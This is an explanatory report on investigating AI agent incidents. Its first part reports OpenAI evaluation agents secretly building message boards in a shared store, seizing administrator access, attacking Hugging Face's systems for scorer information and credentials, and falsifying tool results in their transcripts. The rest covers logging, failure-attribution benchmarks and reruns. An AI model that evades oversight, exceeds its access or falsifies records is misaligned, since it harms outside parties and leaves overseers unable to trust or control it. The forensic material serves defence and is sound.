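| Question | One account | Another account | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What were the agents looking for? | OpenAI: solutions to the exercises | METR: mainly information about the scorer | Many agents wanted both |
| Did agents falsify records? | OpenAI: no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see | METR: about 7 per cent of transcripts contain some falsified tool results | The two may refer to different logs |
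| When did the main message board begin on 8 July? | OpenAI: 16:01 | METR: about 23:00 | OpenAI may count the first folder, and METR the first message |
| When did agents first gain full control of an outside sandbox on 9 July? | Hugging Face: by 04:01 | OpenAI: 11:34 | Unknown |
| How many Hugging Face credentials did an agent find on 10 July? | OpenAI: 14 | METR: two | METR may count only the first ones the agent tested |

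The seven-hour difference over the message board shows why investigators need more than one kind of record. METR writes that the agent that started the board discovered it could create folders and posted a message seven hours later. A server log would show a new folder at 16:01, but only the transcript could show that the first folders were tests.

The disagreement over falsified records is more serious. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which the recorded result of a tool call differed from what the command had produced. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. Better falsifications would have been harder to find. METR also could not rule out changes to the message board, because agents had gained control of the system that stored it before OpenAI made the copy.

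An investigator should therefore compare a trace with records the agent could not change. Network logs could work if the company stores them separately. The victim's records are also useful, although in this case the attackers had administrator access to parts of the victim's systems too.

### What each kind of evidence contributed

Knowledge of OpenAI's architecture, the agents' traces and Hugging Face's records answered different parts of the investigation.

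| Question | Knowledge of the architecture | Traces and messages | Hugging Face's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| How could isolated agents cooperate? | They shared a store in which they could create folders | They used the folder names as messages | No direct evidence |
| Who carried out the attack? | The server name belonged to OpenAI's package store | Agents described their own part in it | The server name, credentials and storage account matched OpenAI's findings |
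| What did they reach? | Which of OpenAI's systems the store connected to | What the agents tried and believed they had obtained | Which of Hugging Face's machines, credentials and code it had to check or repair |
| Why did they do it? | The scorer did not check transcripts | Agents believed that it did | Actions from which Hugging Face could only infer a motive |

Knowing the system's architecture helped investigators most in deciding where to search and how to interpret what they found. Once they knew that the store carried messages, they could copy its contents and select every transcript that mentioned the relevant part of it. Once they knew how the scorer worked, they could see that the agents had acted on a false belief. But they could not determine from either fact which agents had taken part, and under the original design those agents were supposed to be isolated from each other.

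### Repairs and later findings

On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It blocked ExploitGym and later removed the store from the evaluation environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI had already removed one message board when it replaced the store on 6 July, and agents built another within three days. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was active, and replacing the store did not change what that model had learned. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvised communication. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more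 common.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator control. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. Dubach notes that OpenAI says Astra itself was not involved in the incident.

OpenAI now plans to monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Unauthorised coordination between agents will be among the behaviours that can trigger escalation. Such a rule might have changed the responders' decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue even though they had found the message board.

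Shortly before METR began its work at OpenAI, it called for AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR wanted these investigations to establish the motives behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. The Hugging Face investigation covered the motives, but its agreed scope excluded the effects of training, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of those effects.

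## Finding the cause of a failure from an agent's records

Few companies could bring in outside researchers to study more than a thousand transcripts, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. If an agent leaks a file or pays the wrong person, most companies will have to find the cause themselves from whatever records they kept.

### What investigators need to keep

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, advises organisations in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) to log every prompt, output and tool call, together with the time, the account responsible and an identifier that links entries from the same session across services. They should keep the model's raw output because a model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so investigators can't recover a lost answer by asking again.

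Both the evidence and the best way to contain an incident depend on the system's architecture. The table below draws on the framework's lists.

| System | Evidence to keep | Ways to contain an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model application | Standing instructions, user's prompts, model version and settings, raw outputs | Check inputs, filter content, make outputs less random |
| Application that retrieves documents | All of the above, plus the documents retrieved for each answer and a copy of the search database | Quarantine the suspect source and check what the search returns |
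| Agent | Prompts and outputs, plus every tool call with its inputs and results, login records and the logs of outside services | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, reduce permissions |

Suppose the office assistant forwards a contract to a stranger because of a phrase in a document in the supplier folder. A responder who treated the assistant as a plain chatbot might add a filter for that phrase, which would leave the document in the folder and the assistant able to send email. A responder who knew the architecture would disable the email tool and quarantine the folder.

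Containment can also destroy evidence. For applications with memory, CoSAI recommends resetting the memory and purging old conversations, but these may hold the only copy of the note an attacker planted. The framework therefore calls for responders to make forensic copies first. It also says that its forensics advice assumes unlimited resources, and that in practice organisations have to decide in advance what they can keep.

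Investigators need some idea of what could have gone wrong before they can decide which records matter. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors are development choices, such as the training data, standing instructions and supporting software. Contextual factors arise in a particular use, such as an ambiguous task, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that it thinks like a person.

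One incident can have causes in all three groups, and each group requires different records. An investigator who suspects a system factor needs the history of changes to the software, while one who suspects a contextual factor needs a record of what the tools returned that day. When Ezell and colleagues applied the scheme to EchoLeak, they could identify possible factors in each group from public information, but they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the email's commands for the user's or had recognised that they weren't the user's and followed them anyway. Microsoft might need to fix these two faults differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

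### Three answers to "what caused this?"

Suppose the company also uses agents to pay invoices. An attacker has put a false record, with a new account number for the printing supplier, in the folder that suppliers can write to. A week later, the trace of one payment looks like this:

| Step | Component | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Received the request "Pay the printing supplier's March invoice" and asked for the supplier's bank details |
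| 2 | Retrieval agent | Found an approved record and a newer one in the supplier folder, and returned the newer one |
| 3 | Checking agent | Confirmed that the amount on the invoice matched the order |
| 4 | Payment agent | Sent £8,400 to the attacker's account |

The harm appears at step 4, so that is the right place to start containing it, by suspending the payment agent and calling the bank. But the payment agent paid the account it was given, and a replacement would probably do the same.

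The earliest error is at step 2, where the retrieval agent passed over a record the company had approved and chose one that outsiders could edit. Developers could fix this by making the agent search only approved records. But an attacker who changed the approved record would still get paid.

The system had no rule that somebody must confirm a supplier's new bank details before the first payment to the new account. Such a rule would have stopped both attacks. A trace records what components did, and no component had this job, so someone who searches the trace only for a faulty step will not notice that the check was missing.

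Researchers also disagree about which step to blame. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. In this trace, that is step 2. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes account of each component's role. By that standard, step 3 is to blame if the checking agent's instructions told it to verify bank details, because the system could still have recovered until that check failed. If the instructions covered only the amount, step 2 is to blame. An investigator would need to read those instructions to decide, and many logs omit them.

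Even the first definition leaves room for judgement. The coordinator could have prevented the theft by asking for details "from the approved list", but people could disagree about whether leaving out those words was a mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several steps are often plausibly responsible for a failure, and proposes a benchmark that keeps different annotators' answers and reasons.

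### The Who&When experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find the cause of a failure from an agent's records. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed attempts to answer questions that required tools such as a web browser. In 126 of the logs, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for that question, and these logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

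Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. They divided the logs among themselves, discussed every case that any of them had marked uncertain, and then checked each other's work. This took about 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their initial labels. Nobody reran the systems to see what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly, so the labels rely on the experts' judgement of that.

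The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be a mistake. In binary search, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake until one step was left. The researchers ran each method with and without giving the model the correct answer to the original question.

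The figures below are averages over the short and long logs, with and without that answer.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's figures of 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step come from different methods. The model identified the agent most accurately when it read the whole record at once, but it then did worse than chance at finding the step. The best method for finding the step beat random choice by less than three percentage points on average.

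The reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did little better, and o1 found the right step in at most 13.8 per cent of the long logs.

The methods worked better in aggregate. Across all the long logs, each correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive mistake. A developer choosing which agent to improve could use that result, but it would not help an investigator explain a single payment.

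### What newer models and methods achieve

Results from 2026 are much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave Who&When logs to several recent models. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods, but only on the short logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) kept the old GPT-4o but gave it a better procedure, EMFA.

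| Source | Model or method | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, step by step | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Best method tested | 45.2% | Not tested |
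| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o with EMFA | 50.0% | 32.8% |

The differences between the newer models are unreliable. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with test sets of about 63 short and 28 long logs, so one long log would change a score by 3.6 points. The improvement since 2025 is much larger than that, but these models still chose the wrong step in nearly half of the short logs and at least 60 per cent of the long ones.

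EMFA's score suggests that procedure matters as much as the model. EMFA first turns the log into a map of which steps used information from which earlier steps. It traces this map backwards from the visible failure, marking where each error began, spread or was corrected, and separately looks for agents stuck in a loop. It then uses the model to choose, from up to four candidates, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. For the false payment, EMFA would follow the account number from step 4 back to step 2, and could skip the check of the amount.

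Some models may contain more information about the mistake than they put in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier found the right step in 47.6 per cent of the short logs, while the model itself, given the best prompt, found it in 14.3 per cent. The comparison is not entirely even, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples. The technique also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of a hosted model do not have.

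A low score can come from a poor log as well as a poor method. According to Chen and colleagues, developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases, because the logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen's team therefore built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with complete traces, and measured how much worse an analyst model did when they removed parts of the record.

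| What the analyst model received | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task, agents and architecture | 57% | 23% |
| No record of what each agent read | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

This is direct evidence that knowing a system's architecture helps to explain its failures. Removing the description lowered accuracy in finding the step by seven percentage points, but the description also contained the task's instructions, so not all of the loss is due to architecture. Removing what the agents had read lowered accuracy by 11 points. For the false payment, the description would include the checking agent's instructions, and the record of what the retrieval agent read would show that it had also seen the approved account number.

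Trained models can do better on the kinds of failure they learned from. *ASCon* (2026) reports 63.9 per cent accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure, on a main test set that differs from Who&When. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, doesn't rely on experts' opinions about the cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), each of the benchmark's 12,326 failures has a known cause, because it was made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. However, an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

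### Changing one step and running it again

Investigators can also test a suspected cause. For the false payment, they could restore a copy of the system as it was just before step 3, connect it to a test bank account, and run it in two versions:

```
version A: continue with the record the retrieval agent returned    20 runs
version B: continue with the approved record instead                20 runs
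compare how often each version pays the attacker's account
```

If version A pays the attacker 18 times and version B never does, the false record very probably caused the wrong payment. The team could then run a third version that keeps the false record but asks a person to confirm new bank details. If that version never pays the attacker either, the missing confirmation step was very probably a cause too. Rerunning can show which changes would have prevented the harm, but not which of them the company should have made.

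Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody should attribute an agent's failure to something in its history without evidence from an executed counterfactual. Someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot tell a cause from something that coincided with the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model classified one paper as restoring a system partway through a run and letting the same agent continue, and the other classified three that way.

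Several tools do not fully test whether a step caused a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step and reruns everything after it where software can execute the steps, but otherwise predicts what would have happened. EMFA also relies on a model's prediction. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns the agent, repeating a step many times to measure how the outcomes change, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that its validation covers only two artificial examples.

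#### Random outputs

A model may respond differently to the same text, so one rerun proves little. Suppose version A, which contains the false record, pays the attacker in 6 of 20 runs and avoids the theft in the other 14. A single run of version B that avoids the theft is then weak evidence that the false record caused it. The team needs many runs of both versions, which can be expensive for an agent that works for hours.

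Tools can behave randomly too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used fixed commands instead of a model, to test whether the environment alone would repeat itself. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved copies had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem.

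The final test result was the same in every case, so these differences might not have mattered. Nobody has yet measured how much they would change the behaviour of an agent that uses a model.

#### Changed models

If a company rents its model, the provider may have updated or retired the version involved, in which case the rerun tests a different system. If the new model refuses to pay the attacker, the investigators cannot tell whether the false record mattered less than they thought or the model has improved. Recording the exact version helps only while the provider still offers it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact repetition may be impossible with hosted models, as it was with the one service they tried.

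#### Live data

An agent's environment can be hard to restore for a rerun because emails arrive, web pages change and login tokens expire after the incident. Even a simulated environment can be hard to restore. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, by executing the recorded code again without any new model calls. The printed outputs, database changes and test results all matched the original in 42 runs, and in 68 when they reset the random number generator before each interaction.

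Most of the mismatches were superficial. In 25 cases, the replay first differed in text about when a login token would expire, and 24 of those still ended with the right database contents. But two replays that passed every check could differ in ways that mattered later. In one case, the replays had different login tokens, and when Liu and Lu added the same extra commands to both, the service let one change a playlist and refused the other.

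The original error may also have changed the data. If the retrieval agent had copied the false account number into the finance system, replacing its message to the other agents would not undo that. The payment agent might still read the false number there, and the investigators would wrongly conclude that the message had no effect. They would have to restore the system to a point before step 2 and correct the error there.

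Rerunning has so far helped only modestly in finding the step that caused a failure. When Chen and colleagues let an analyst model rerun parts of the failed tasks, its accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent.

### What the records leave out

The record of the Hugging Face attack contains more than 17,000 actions, far more than any log in Who&When. In the 2025 tests, accuracy in finding the right step fell to nearly zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. EMFA performed better on long logs, but the longest had only 130 steps. Using a language model to read a large log adds another risk, because the log of a prompt injection contains the injected text, which could manipulate that model too. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools, and suggests running them in an isolated environment.

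**Tools outside the monitored area.** The payment trace shows that the retrieval agent opened the false record, but not who wrote the record or when. To find that out, the company needs the folder's edit history, which an outside storage provider may hold. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent using a browser, where screenshots may not show that somebody agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. They recommend recording a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, but a company can do this only for tools it controls or whose suppliers cooperate.

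**Logs an agent can alter.** METR found transcripts at OpenAI in which agents had falsified the results of tool calls. If the payment agent could write to its own log, an attacker who controlled it could replace the account number in the log with the approved one. The bank's statement would still show where the money went. The company can reduce this risk by sending each entry to a separate service as soon as it is written, using credentials that allow entries to be added but not changed or deleted.

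**Retention.** Full logs contain people's emails, names and bank details, and European law limits how long organisations may keep personal data. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. If the printing supplier complained about the missing payment after 45 days, a 30-day log would already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent makes financial decisions. An organisation could also remove personal details from older logs, but in this case that would remove the account number, which investigators need most.

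**Stated reasoning.** Many models write out reasoning before they act, and investigators can find false assumptions or harmful plans in it. But the text may not reflect what caused the action. The payment agent might write "the account matches our records" without having opened the approved record. The list of tool calls would show that it never opened the record, but not why it paid, since many explanations may fit the same calls. Ezell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide its intentions instead of behaving better.

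If the payment agent says it trusted the account number because a colleague supplied it, investigators can also test that by rerunning the task with only the source named in the text changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study that moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

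### CAST: why the safeguard was missing

For failures with no single faulty component, the Five Eyes agencies recommend CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. In CAST, investigators treat an accident as a failure of control, and ask why the people, rules and machines that were meant to keep the system safe did not do so. The analysis has five parts:

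1. Describe the loss and the safety limit that the system broke. Here, the company should pay only accounts that it has confirmed.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who instructs whom and what information comes back.
3. For each person and component, work out what they were responsible for, what they knew, and why their action seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, gradual changes or pressure to save time.
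5. Recommend changes and assign somebody to follow them up.

In the payment case, this might lead investigators to talk to people who don't appear in the trace. Suppose they learn that a finance clerk used to phone suppliers whenever bank details changed, but never wrote this down. When the developers automated invoice payments, they copied the written procedure, so they left out the call. The finance team assumed that the checking agent had taken it over. The security team knew that suppliers could write to the folder, but thought it held only brochures and quotes.

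Each group had acted reasonably on what it knew. A search for one faulty component would probably end with a fix to the retrieval agent, and the company would still have no check on new bank details. CAST would lead to broader changes. The company could make the payment software refuse unconfirmed accounts, send the finance team a weekly list of changed bank details, and require developers to consult the people who do a job before automating it.

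Agents at OpenAI soon started new message boards after the company rebuilt its package store, which shows the risk of a narrower repair. An investigator using CAST would also ask why the leaders who restarted the evaluations never heard about the original board.

CAST takes time and depends on interviews, so its results can vary with who does the analysis and how candid people are. No accuracy score shows whether the investigators drew the right control structure. They may also have a long list of contributing factors and little idea of which mattered most. Reruns can test some of the proposed repairs, such as whether payment software that refuses unconfirmed accounts would have stopped the £8,400 payment, but not whether the finance team would read a weekly list. A company could reasonably save CAST for serious losses and repeated failures, and use a trace and a few reruns for minor ones,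 such as an agent sending a report to the wrong printer.
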